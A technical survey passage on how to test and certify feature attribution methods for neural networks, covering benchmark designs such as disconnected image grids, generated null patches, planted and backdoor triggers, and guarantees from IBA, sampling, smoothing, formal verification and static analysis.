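Networks with hand-set weights are small and artificial. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) kept the weights of trained image networks and changed the connections instead. They arranged four photographs in a grid and gave each photograph its own classifier at the end of the network, with no connection to the other three photographs. Each classifier therefore cannot use three quarters of the grid.

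The measure is the share of positive attribution scores that falls on the connected photograph. The gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients were almost perfect, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly 0. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph does not change the network's output.

When two photographs in opposite corners showed the same class, Grad-CAM gave high scores to both, even though one was disconnected. Grad-CAM multiplies each channel of a late layer by that channel's average gradient over the whole grid. The same channels are active in the disconnected photograph, so it receives the same score. RISE, which averages the results of many random masks, was unreliable on about half the images, because a disconnected pixel's score rises whenever it shares a mask with a pixel that matters.

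All of these errors are false positives. The measure cannot detect false negatives, since a map with one positive pixel in the connected photograph and zeros everywhere else would get a perfect result. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot judge the scores inside the connected photograph, because nobody knows which parts of it the network uses.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) extended the study to seven architectures and to LRP. LRP was also almost perfect on the disconnected grids, but according to the paper, some of its rules can give high relevance to pixels with no influence, depending on how the function is written. For example, let $h_1=x_1+x_2$ and $h_2=x_2$, and let the output be $h_1-h_2$, which always equals $x_1$. At $(1,1)$ the output is 1. The z+ rule ignores the negative contribution of $h_2$ and passes all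 the relevance to $h_1$, which splits it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The unused input $x_2$ therefore scores 0.5, and so does $x_1$, although it contributed the whole output.

The second study also used ordinary grids, in which all four photographs can influence the output. Versions of LRP that strongly favor positive contributions put most of their positive scores on the correct photograph, while versions that treat both signs almost equally did poorly at the input layer. Rao and colleagues attribute this difference to the way the first group carries the signs from the final layer down to the pixels. These versions drop the negative contributions in the layers between, so those parts of the network's computation do not appear on the map.

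### Patches made to order

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, left a trained network as it was and generated the inputs. They started from an image of random noise and used optimisation to produce two patches. The first activates class $a$. The second activates another class but should be a *null feature* for $a$, meaning that it has no effect on the output $\Phi_a$. To achieve this, they penalised

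$$\bigl(\Phi_a(\text{both})-\Phi_a(\text{first only})\bigr)^2+\bigl(\Phi_a(\text{second only})-\Phi_a(\text{noise})\bigr)^2,$$

so that adding the second patch changes nothing whether or not the first one is present. They made 1,000 such images and measured how much of the score for class $a$ landed on the null patch.

In a second experiment, either of two patches alone could produce the same output, as in logical OR. The experiment measured the correlation between the two patches' total scores. A negative correlation means that when one patch's score is higher, the other's tends to be lower.

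| Method | Score on the null patch | Correlation between two sufficient patches |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | −0.680 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.243 |
| IBA | 0.211 | −0.223 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.452 | −0.571 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.212 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.310 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | −0.130 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.221 |

Khakzar and colleagues describe the first column as a share of all the scores, which is hard to reconcile with a value above 1, but the order of the methods is still informative. Extremal Perturbation was the best at avoiding the null patch and the worst at crediting both sufficient patches. Both results follow from its search for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, since that region may include only one of the sufficient patches. A low score from this method is therefore reasonable evidence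 that the network can do without a region, but poor evidence that the region is irrelevant. IBA also favoured one patch in some of the paper's examples.

The correlations are not false-negative rates. If two patches score 0.6 and 0.4 in half the images and 0.4 and 0.6 in the rest, their correlation is −1, although neither ever scores low. A high correlation can also be misleading. Guided backpropagation has the highest, but it highlights the null patch too, and Khakzar and colleagues suspect that methods like this give high scores to both patches only because they give high scores to everything.

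DeepSHAP came last here, although it passed in AttributionLab when signs were ignored. The unused pixels in AttributionLab were plain background, while here they form a pattern that strongly activates another class. Tests with blank backgrounds may therefore make a method look better than it would on a photograph with several objects.

The optimisation used by Khakzar and colleagues ensures only that replacing the whole null patch with noise has a small effect, so their claim that the design guarantees the patch contributes nothing is too strong. Smaller changes within the patch could still affect class $a$, in which case a non-zero gradient in the patch would be correct. Zhang and colleagues add that nobody knows which parts of a generated patch matter or how.

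### Planting a feature in the training data

In the remaining designs, researchers train a network on data in which they know what predicts the label. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image stacks two blocks in random order, one with a handwritten digit and one with a pattern that carries no information about the label. The gradient highlighted both blocks in networks with ordinary training, but mainly the digit in networks trained to resist small malicious changes to the input.

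High scores on the uninformative block are false positives if "used" means that the block helped identify the digit. But the digit could be in either position, so the network has to examine both. Replacing the uninformative block with a second digit might well change the output, so a low score there would not show that the network ignores that part of the image.

A network may not even use the features the researcher planted. Many models can be equally accurate while relying on different information, which Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with a dataset of two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and the other had two round objects in similar positions. The trained network classified both images correctly, and still did when shown only the objects near the edge. When shown only the central objects, it was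 right half the time. They concluded that it completely ignored the centre. If so, a low score for the central object would be correct, but a benchmark based on the assumption that the network used both objects would count it as an error.

Their evidence doesn't quite prove this. Let $e$ stand for the edge object and $c$ for the central one, with values of 1 for round, −1 for rectangular and 0 for absent, and suppose the network answers "round" when

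$$3e+c+2.5>0.$$

This network passes and fails the same tests. It classifies both full images and both edge objects correctly, but without the edge objects it classifies both central objects as "round". Yet in the image with two rectangles, replacing only the central one with a round object raises the sum from −1.5 to 0.5 and changes the answer. To show that a network ignores an object, one has to change that object while keeping the rest of the image in place.

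Zhou, Booth, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, reduce the doubt about which inputs a network used by altering the labels as well as the images. Suppose someone relabels photographs at random as class 1 or class 2, then adds a watermark to every photograph in class 2. On new images altered the same way, a network that used only the original content would be right half the time, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark. Zhou and colleagues tested saliency maps and two kinds of explanation for text networks on data altered in similar ways, and found deficiencies in all three.

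High accuracy proves that the network uses something in the watermark, but not that it uses every pixel. If one corner is enough to recognise the watermark, scores of 0 for the other pixels may be correct. The experiment can therefore show that a map is wrong if it gives the entire watermark a low score, but it cannot show whether a score of 0 for a single pixel inside the watermark is correct.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, use a backdoor attack to plant a trigger. They retrain a network on data in which some images carry the trigger and a false label, so that the trigger later controls the prediction. They then take an image with the trigger and replace its highest-scoring pixels with the corresponding pixels of the clean original. If the attribution map has located the trigger, the network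 should return to its original prediction. The replacement pixels come from a real photograph, which avoids the black squares and grey dots of other masking tests.

They criticise most of the earlier designs. In their view, the disconnected grids only partly reveal the correct scores, and Khakzar and colleagues gave no evidence linking the generated patches to particular scores. They also object to an earlier benchmark with visible triggers, because it could not guarantee that the trigger alone changed the prediction. However, their own test is weak at checking low scores. If replacing half of the trigger disables it, a map that gives the other half 0 still gets full marks.

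None of these designs covers deliberate deception, and someone can train a network so that an input it uses gets a low score.

### Finding a shortcut without knowing what it is

In all these experiments, the researcher knows what to look for, but a developer checking a medical network usually does not, because the shortcut could be a tag, a scanner artefact or something nobody has thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim trained networks that verifiably relied on a planted artefact. They then tested whether attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation could reveal the artefact to a user who had not been told what it was.

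The explanations were ineffective when the artefact was unknown, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. A blur has no outline on a heatmap, so a high score for the background shows the user that it matters but not that its sharpness is the reason. If the background scores low, the user has no prompt to examine it. A developer who finds no suspicious region on the maps therefore has little reason to conclude that the network uses no shortcut. Attribution maps also sometimes suggested that a network depended on an artefact when it did not.

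## Methods that attach a guarantee to a low score

A developer who doesn't know which shortcut to look for needs a proof that low scores are right for every region, not just for a planted one. Schulz and colleagues offered such a proof with IBA, and researchers in logic, statistics and software verification have developed others. The proofs differ in what they establish about an input, how much computation they need and how large the network can be.

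### How IBA adds noise

IBA takes a trained network and leaves its weights alone. It works on a hidden layer that still has the layout of the picture, so each location in the layer corresponds to a part of the image. There it replaces every activation $R$ with a mixture of signal and noise:

$$Z=\lambda R+(1-\lambda)\varepsilon.$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ comes from a normal distribution with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ that the activation has across the dataset, so later layers still receive values of the usual size. With $\lambda=1$ the activation passes unchanged, and with $\lambda=0$ only noise passes. The values of $\lambda$ for all the activations form a mask, and IBA looks for the mask that minimises

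$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_I.$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is small when the noisy network gives the target class a high probability, and $\mathcal{L}_I$ estimates how much information gets past the noise. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes that information. In a layer with $k$ activations, the mask blocked everything when $\beta$ was $1000/k$ or more, and the probability of the correct class fell to 0.

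Schulz and colleagues developed two ways to find the mask. The per-sample version fits a new mask to each image. It starts with $\lambda$ at about 0.993 everywhere and takes 10 optimisation steps, each on 10 copies of the image with different noise, so one heatmap takes 100 noisy runs. The readout version trains a small second network on the whole training set to predict the mask from activations at several depths. Each heatmap then takes a single run of the network. They recommend the per-sample version, which performs better.

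### Counting the bits

The quantity IBA tries to limit is the mutual information between $R$ and $Z$:

$$I[R,Z]=\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[D_{KL}(P(Z|R)\,\|\,P(Z))\bigr].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only if they are the same. $P(Z|R)$ is the distribution of the mixture for a known activation, and $P(Z)$ is its distribution over all images. Nobody can compute $P(Z)$ for a real network, so Schulz and colleagues replace it with a simple stand-in $Q$, which treats every activation as independent and normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying and dividing by the density of $Q$ inside the logarithm gives

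$$I[R,Z]=\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[D_{KL}(P(Z|R)\,\|\,Q)\bigr]-D_{KL}(P(Z)\,\|\,Q).$$

A divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term cannot lower the estimate. The remaining expression, $\mathcal{L}_I$, is therefore an upper bound on the mutual information. For a normally distributed activation and a constant $\lambda$ of 0.5, the true value is 0.5 bits and the bound is 0.64 bits.

Both distributions in $\mathcal{L}_I$ are normal, so the divergence has a simple formula, which *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* writes out. For an activation $z$ standard deviations from its mean, it becomes

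$$-\ln(1-\lambda)+\frac{(1-\lambda)^2+\lambda^2z^2}{2}-\frac12.$$

Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts the result to bits.

| $\lambda$ | $z$ | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 4.94 |
| 1 | any | infinite |

The last row describes the original network, in which every activation would have an infinite score in bits. The scores therefore measure how much information passes through the noisy network and depend on the coefficient $\beta$.

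A usable signal can also remain when the score is near zero. The heatmap adds up the bits over all channels at a location, and the layers that Schulz and colleagues chose have 512 channels. If each channel has $\lambda=0.1$ and $z=1$, it contributes only 0.022 bits, and the location scores about 11 bits. A later unit that adds the 512 channels receives a signal of $51\sigma$ in noise with a standard deviation of about $20\sigma$, which is easy to detect.

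Those 11 bits may be hard to see on the finished heatmap. Each location covers 8 by 8 pixels, so spreading the bits evenly gives 0.18 bits per pixel. That would look almost blank on the scale of one of the paper's examples, where monkeys' faces score up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree scores close to zero.

IBA never produces an exact zero, because it computes $\lambda$ with a sigmoid, which is always positive. With ten optimisation steps of the usual size, $\lambda$ falls no lower than about 0.007, which leaves roughly 0.05 bits over 512 channels at $z=1$. That is small enough to ignore in most cases, but the user still has to decide what counts as "close to zero".

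### What a score of zero bits guarantees

If a location scores zero and the noisy network still predicts the target class, the network can make this prediction for this image with noise in place of the activations at that location. Schulz and colleagues caution that the information "might still be used when no noise is added".

The guarantee has an advantage over occlusion because it covers all the low-scoring locations jointly, since IBA adds noise to them at the same time. With two inputs joined by logical OR, occlusion gives both a score of 0, while IBA has to let at least one through. But IBA may block the other, and Schulz and colleagues warn that the per-sample version can discard some of the evidence when an image contains several objects of the same class.

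A model can still depend on an input that noise could replace without changing the output much. The loan model from the first section approves any income of at least 20,000. Suppose incomes average 40,000 with a standard deviation of 8,000, and IBA adds its noise directly to the income of an applicant who earns 50,000. If noise replaced the income entirely, the value would fall below 20,000 in only about 0.6% of draws, so the model would almost always still approve the application. With a moderate penalty on information, IBA would therefore block the income almost completely, although the decision depends on nothing else.

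The guarantee also covers hidden activations rather than pixels, so a pixel can be needed for the answer even if its location scores zero. Suppose a hidden layer has two locations, $h_1=x_1$ and $h_2=x_1+x_2$, and the network outputs "yes" if $h_2>1.5$. At $(x_1,x_2)=(1,1)$ the output is "yes". The output depends only on $h_2$, so IBA can replace $h_1$ with noise and give the first location zero bits. But setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers $h_2$ to 1 and changes the output.

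This overlap is large in real networks. A unit in the VGG-16 layer that Schulz and colleagues use responds to a square of 60 by 60 pixels, and neighbouring units are 8 pixels apart. If the tracks in the photograph of the train score highly and the locomotive scores zero, the units centred on the tracks may still respond to the lower part of the locomotive. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* makes the related criticism that stretching the hidden map over the image and combining its channels only approximates the information in the input.

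### An average bound and a mask made for one image

Mutual information is an average over images, but a heatmap shows one image, so the bound need not hold for each image. In the example with a normally distributed activation and $\lambda=0.5$, IBA reports 1.18 bits for an image with $z=2$. The divergence from the true distribution $P(Z)$, which the score is supposed to bound from above, is 1.58 bits. In this example the score is too low whenever the activation is more than about 1.33 standard deviations from its mean, and too high otherwise.

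The appendix of *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* wrongly equates the mutual information with the divergence for a single input. The mistake is harmless when $\lambda$ is exactly 0, because the later layers then receive only noise from that activation, whatever the average is. It matters if someone treats a small positive score as a limit on the information in one picture.

The mask causes a further problem because it depends on the image. Schulz and colleagues show in an appendix that $Z$ then need not have the same mean and variance as $R$, even though the noise does. The pattern of the noise can also carry information about the image to the later layers. In the per-sample version, the optimisation uses the target class, and it can push the network towards that class by blocking evidence against it.

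The paper's measurements show how strong this effect is. The original ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of the test photographs correctly. With masks fitted at the paper's preferred penalty of $10/k$, the same network classified 98.4% correctly. The masks therefore corrected at least nine in ten of its errors, and for those photographs the original network never made the "surviving" prediction. The readout version isn't given the class of a new image, and its accuracy fell to 66.0% at the same penalty.

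With a penalty ten times as large, accuracy with the per-sample masks dropped to 42.7%. The noise now changed most predictions, and the low scores guaranteed nothing for those images. A user can check for both problems by comparing the network's predictions before and after adding the noise, and should discard the map if they differ.

*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) argues more broadly that bottlenecks added after training disturb a network in ways that were absent from its training, so the results may not describe its normal behaviour. The same concern applies to the black squares and grey dots used in masking tests, although IBA's noise at least has a realistic mean and spread.

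### Later versions of IBA

Moving the noise from the hidden layer to the pixels would remove the problem of overlapping units. But the stand-in $Q$ fits early layers badly, so IBA overestimates the information there and blocks too much. In an example from *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, a broom that IBA highlights in a later layer of VGG-16 disappears from the map as the noise moves towards the input.

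The paper's remedy, InputIBA, first runs ordinary IBA on a deep layer. It then trains a generative model to find a pixel noise pattern that produces the same noisy activations in that layer. It uses this pattern as a better stand-in while fitting the final mask. Computing one map takes 24 seconds on VGG-16.

The better stand-in changes what zero bits means. Let $\lambda_G$ be the first pixel mask and $\Lambda$ the final one. A pixel's information, in bits, is now the divergence between two distributions that are identical when $\lambda_G=1$, so a pixel that the first mask lets through completely gets zero bits, however much of it $\Lambda$ passes on. InputIBA's map shows the mask $\Lambda$ instead, and a value of 0 in that map does mean that noise replaced the pixel. This is closer to what readers want to know, but the score no longer has a unit.

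Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea to transformers in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, and used it to study how information flows through the layers of language models. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) extends it to models such as CLIP, which match pictures with captions. This version needs no class labels, because the mask for either the picture or the caption only has to preserve the match with the other.

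In a transformer, the attribution map depends heavily on the layer where IBA is applied. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, ran IBA on several layers of one network and got different maps for the same prediction. For one photograph, an early layer highlighted a barrel, while two later layers highlighted the top and bottom of the wheels. No layer was best for most images. A region can score zero in a late layer because attention has already copied its content elsewhere.

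Their method, CoIBA, adds noise in many layers at once and uses the same $\lambda$ for a given image patch in all of them. On ViT-H, the largest network they tested, removing the lowest-scoring pixels first harmed the predictions less with CoIBA's scores than with IBA's (66.95 against 62.29 on their scale, where higher is better). They claim to guarantee that the discarded activations are unnecessary in every targeted layer.

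That guarantee still doesn't cover the pixels. In ViT-B, a medium-sized transformer, CoIBA adds noise only from the fourth layer onwards. By then the patches have already exchanged information through attention, which can connect any two parts of the picture. Adding noise to a patch at that stage doesn't remove the information that other patches already hold about it. CoIBA's mask also depends on the image, as it does in the method CoIBA builds on.

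Murphy avoids the mismatch between training and testing by training the network with the noise already in it. He put a bottleneck after each of the 36 attention heads of a small vision transformer and added a penalty on information during training. On photographs from 100 classes, accuracy was 69.2% with no attention and 78.2% for an ordinary transformer. The networks with bottlenecks covered the range between, up to about one point below the ordinary transformer. If a head in such a network is measured at zero bits, it passes on nothing in normal use. However, each patch also contributes to the answer directly, so a zero doesn't show that the network ignores the patch.

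### How little a network needs

Even a proof that a network doesn't need part of its input can be uninformative, because networks often stay confident when very little of the input remains. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a text as long as the prediction stayed the same. One model, using a passage of text to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", gave the same answer when the question was cut to just the word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

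All the other words in that question can be removed together without changing the model's prediction, but nobody would conclude that the model ignores "Tesla" and "money" when it reads the full question. Feng and colleagues then trained their models to be uncertain about the fragments left after such removals. Afterwards the models needed more words to keep their predictions, and their accuracy on ordinary examples did not fall. Whether a word can be removed may therefore depend on how a model treats fragments that no user would type.

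Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies*, found that image networks for CIFAR-10 also made confident predictions with 95% of the image masked. That left about 51 of the small image's 1,024 pixels, in which people could not recognise anything. A map that scored the other 973 pixels at zero would satisfy a guarantee that low-scoring pixels are dispensable, even if those pixels contained the whole animal being classified.

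Carter and colleagues argue that these remainders are more than a quirk of strange inputs, because the pixel patterns carry real statistical information about the labels and are enough by themselves for high accuracy on test images. A network that can classify an image from scattered pixels may well use the animal too, so their result does not show that the network ignored the animal.

### Random replacements

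Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, define relevance with many substitutes instead of one. They keep a set $S$ of features, fill in the rest at random to get a new input $\mathbf{y}$, and measure the expected distortion of the output $\Phi$:

$$D(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\bigl(\Phi(\mathbf{x})-\Phi(\mathbf{y})\bigr)^2\right].$$

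For a yes-or-no classifier, the squared difference is 1 when the answer changes and 0 when it doesn't, so $D(S)$ is half the probability of a change. A set $S$ is *$\delta$-relevant* if the prediction stays the same with probability at least $\delta$. Replacing all the features outside a small $\delta$-relevant set at once leaves the prediction unchanged for most random replacements.

Even when $\delta$ is high, the network may use every input. For example, the logical AND of 20 inputs is 0 when all of them are 0. If random bits replace all the inputs, the output changes only when every bit is 1, which has a probability of less than one in a million. The empty set is therefore $\delta$-relevant for $\delta=0.999999$, so no input counts as relevant, although the function uses all 20.

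Finding the smallest $\delta$-relevant set, or even one close to it in size, is extremely hard in the worst case. Macdonald and colleagues report that finding the smallest set is $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete when $1/2 \le \delta < 1$. The problem combines searching over all possible sets with counting, for each set, the replacements that preserve the prediction. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, where $d$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ is any constant between 0 and 1. For 50,000 pixels and $\alpha=0.1$, that factor is about 17,000.

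*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019) proves that the problem remains hard even if the algorithm may miss both the target probability and the target size by some margin. For simpler models, namely decision trees and several related classifiers, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) shows how to find, in polynomial time, relevant sets from which no single feature can be dropped, though these sets may not be the smallest.

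For neural networks, Macdonald and colleagues use a heuristic. They give each pixel a score between 0 and 1, mix the pixel with noise in that proportion, as IBA does with activations, and penalise the sum of the scores. To estimate the distortion quickly, they treat the values entering each layer as normally distributed. The largest network they tested was a VGG-16 retrained on photographs of ten classes. When only a few pixels stayed fixed, their rankings reduced the distortion faster than the other methods did. However, the scores carry no guarantee, because the distortion is only approximated.

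The hardness results apply to finding a small set, though, not to checking one that is already known. To check a set, one can run the network on random replacements and count how often the prediction stays the same. By Hoeffding's inequality, 150 runs are enough to estimate that probability to within 0.1 with 90% confidence, whatever the size of the network.

### Revealing a few features at a time

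Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) build on such sampling in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. They first show the network only the high-scoring features, then reveal a few random low-scoring ones and estimate how often the prediction stays the same. This works with any attribution method and any classifier. If the estimate is 95%, the prediction could still change in the other 5% of cases.

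An earlier method by Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, rules out all exceptions, but for a modified classifier. It hides features at random, keeping each one with probability $q$, and averages the network's outputs over many such draws. Revealing $r$ more features can affect a draw only if at least one of them is kept, which has a probability of at most $qr$. Each class probability therefore changes by at most $qr$, and the prediction cannot change as long as

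$$2qr<p_1-p_2,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the averaged probabilities of the top two classes. With $q=1/8$, $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.1$, the guarantee covers any three additional features.

The guarantee cannot cover many more features, because the gap between two probabilities is at most 1. To certify 30 features at once, $q$ has to be below 1/60, and a network that receives less than 2% of its input usually makes poor predictions. The method has been applied to ResNet-50 and vision transformers, but its guarantee covers only a few patches of the image and applies to the averaged classifier, not the original one.

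### Proofs for every replacement in a range

Verified explanations cover all replacements within a distance $\epsilon$ that the user chooses, and they require no change to the network. A set of features is sufficient in the same sense as in the first section, except that each of the other features may move by at most $\epsilon$. A program called a verifier either proves that the set is sufficient, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

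*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) illustrates the standard procedure with a small network that classifies tumours from nine measurements. The program lets the first measurement vary by up to 0.6, and a verifier checks whether this can change the result. It can't, so the first measurement stays free to vary while the program tests the second, and so on. The first five measurements and the eighth pass. The verifier finds a counterexample for the sixth and runs out of time on the seventh and ninth. The explanation consists of the sixth, seventh and ninth, although the last two may be there only because of the time limit.

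These errors are harmless for someone interested in low scores. A timeout can wrongly add a feature to the explanation, but the program leaves a feature free only when it has a proof. De Palma and colleagues also propose marking features whose checks time out as unknown and continuing to vary them, which separates them from features with actual counterexamples.

Testing features one after another is slow, and *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing them separately in parallel would be wrong, because two features can each be irrelevant alone yet critical together, as with OR. *FAME* therefore computes a linear upper limit on how far each rival class's logit can exceed that of the predicted class. Suppose this limit is −1 at the original image, and that letting three pixels vary can raise it by at most 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Freeing any two of them keeps the limit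 below 0, so the prediction is safe. Freeing all three could raise it to 0.2, so the proof fails. *FAME* looks for the largest set of pixels that can be freed while the limit stays below 0.

In the senses defined in the first section, a free feature is without effect alone, as long as its value moves by no more than $\epsilon$. The proof also covers all the free features jointly. It does not show that they are irrelevant, because another sufficient set may contain them. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with three features in which the first alone fixes the prediction, and so do the second and third together. A program that returns the first feature leaves the other two free, but a program that goes through the features in another order may return the second and third and leave the first free.

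The proof also covers only changes of at most $\epsilon$. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a pixel that cannot change the prediction by moving up to 0.25 may still change it by turning from white to black. A larger $\epsilon$ strengthens the guarantee for each free pixel but usually leaves fewer pixels free.

Verification takes exponential time in the worst case. According to De Palma and colleagues, earlier methods for finding the best explanations hardly scaled beyond networks with tens of nonlinear units. Their method finds useful explanations for networks with hundreds of thousands of these units, including a handwritten-digit network with about 230,000 ReLUs. Its developers had trained that network to be easy to verify, which most networks are not.

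*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) saves time by first proving the result on a smaller, simplified network and refining that network where necessary. It tests this method on digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Boumazouza and colleagues report the first explanations of their type for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The images in these tests are much smaller than the photographs on which people usually draw heatmaps.

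### Tests that control false alarms

Statistical tests take much less computation. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) tests whether the network's output for a feature's real value differs from its outputs for uninformative replacements. In a simple version, the replacements are drawn from the feature's distribution given all the other features. With 99 replacements, the probability that the real value produces the most extreme output by chance is 1 in 100.

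The error rate applies only to features that the test declares important, so the network may still have used a feature that the test does not flag. In the loan model, income decides every application, but the test does not flag it because nearly every replacement income leads to the same approval as the real one. If two columns always hold the same number, a replacement for the second column drawn conditional on the first always equals the original. The test then cannot detect any use of the second column, even if the network uses no other input.

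### Proving that an input is unused

None of these methods shows that a feature is unused, because they all start from one input. Static analysis instead examines the function itself, without running it on examples. Urban and Müller (2018) give the theory for ordinary programs in *An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage*. For a deterministic program that always finishes, their definition of unused data is equivalent to the one in the first section, where an input is unused if changing it never changes the result.

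The easiest way to prove that a network ignored an input is to show that no path leads from that input to the output. In the grids of four photographs described in the previous section, no path leads from a disconnected photograph to the classifier, so the classifier can't use its pixels, however large the network is. In an ordinary trained network, nearly every pixel has some path to the output, so a proof has to show that the effects along all paths cancel or never reach the decision.

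Approximate analysis often misses cancellation between terms. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is always 0 and doesn't use $x$. But if the analysis only tracks the range of each term, which is 0 to 1 for $x$ between −1 and 1, the resulting range for the difference is −1 to 1, so the output is classed as possibly depending on $x$. This kind of error never causes a used input to be classed as unused, but it can make the analysis useless for a large network.

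Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2020) applied static analysis to fairness in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*. Their program divides the possible inputs into regions and tries to prove for each that changing a sensitive attribute, such as sex, never changes the predicted class. Where the proof fails, the program describes the inputs that may receive biased treatment. A lender would need this kind of proof for a protected column, but the number of cases to check can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs, and the method has handled only small networks trained on tabular data.

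The table compares the guarantees, with the largest networks from the work described above.

| Method | What it proves about the low-scoring features | Cost | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBA and CoIBA | Hidden activations are jointly dispensable under one pattern of noise | About 100 runs for IBA | ViT-H |
| Rate-distortion | Exact version: jointly dispensable for most random replacements. Heuristic: nothing | Smallest set: $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete | VGG-16, heuristic only |
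| Sampling | Revealing a few rarely changes the prediction | About 150 runs | Any that can be run repeatedly |
| Smoothing | Revealing any few never changes the averaged prediction | Many runs, and lower accuracy | ResNet-50, vision transformers |
| Verified explanations | Jointly without effect within a distance $\epsilon$ | Exponential in the worst case | About 230,000 ReLUs |
| Independence tests | Nothing | About 100 runs per feature | Any that can be run repeatedly |
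| Static analysis | Unused, or unable to change the class | Exponential in the worst case | Small networks for tables |
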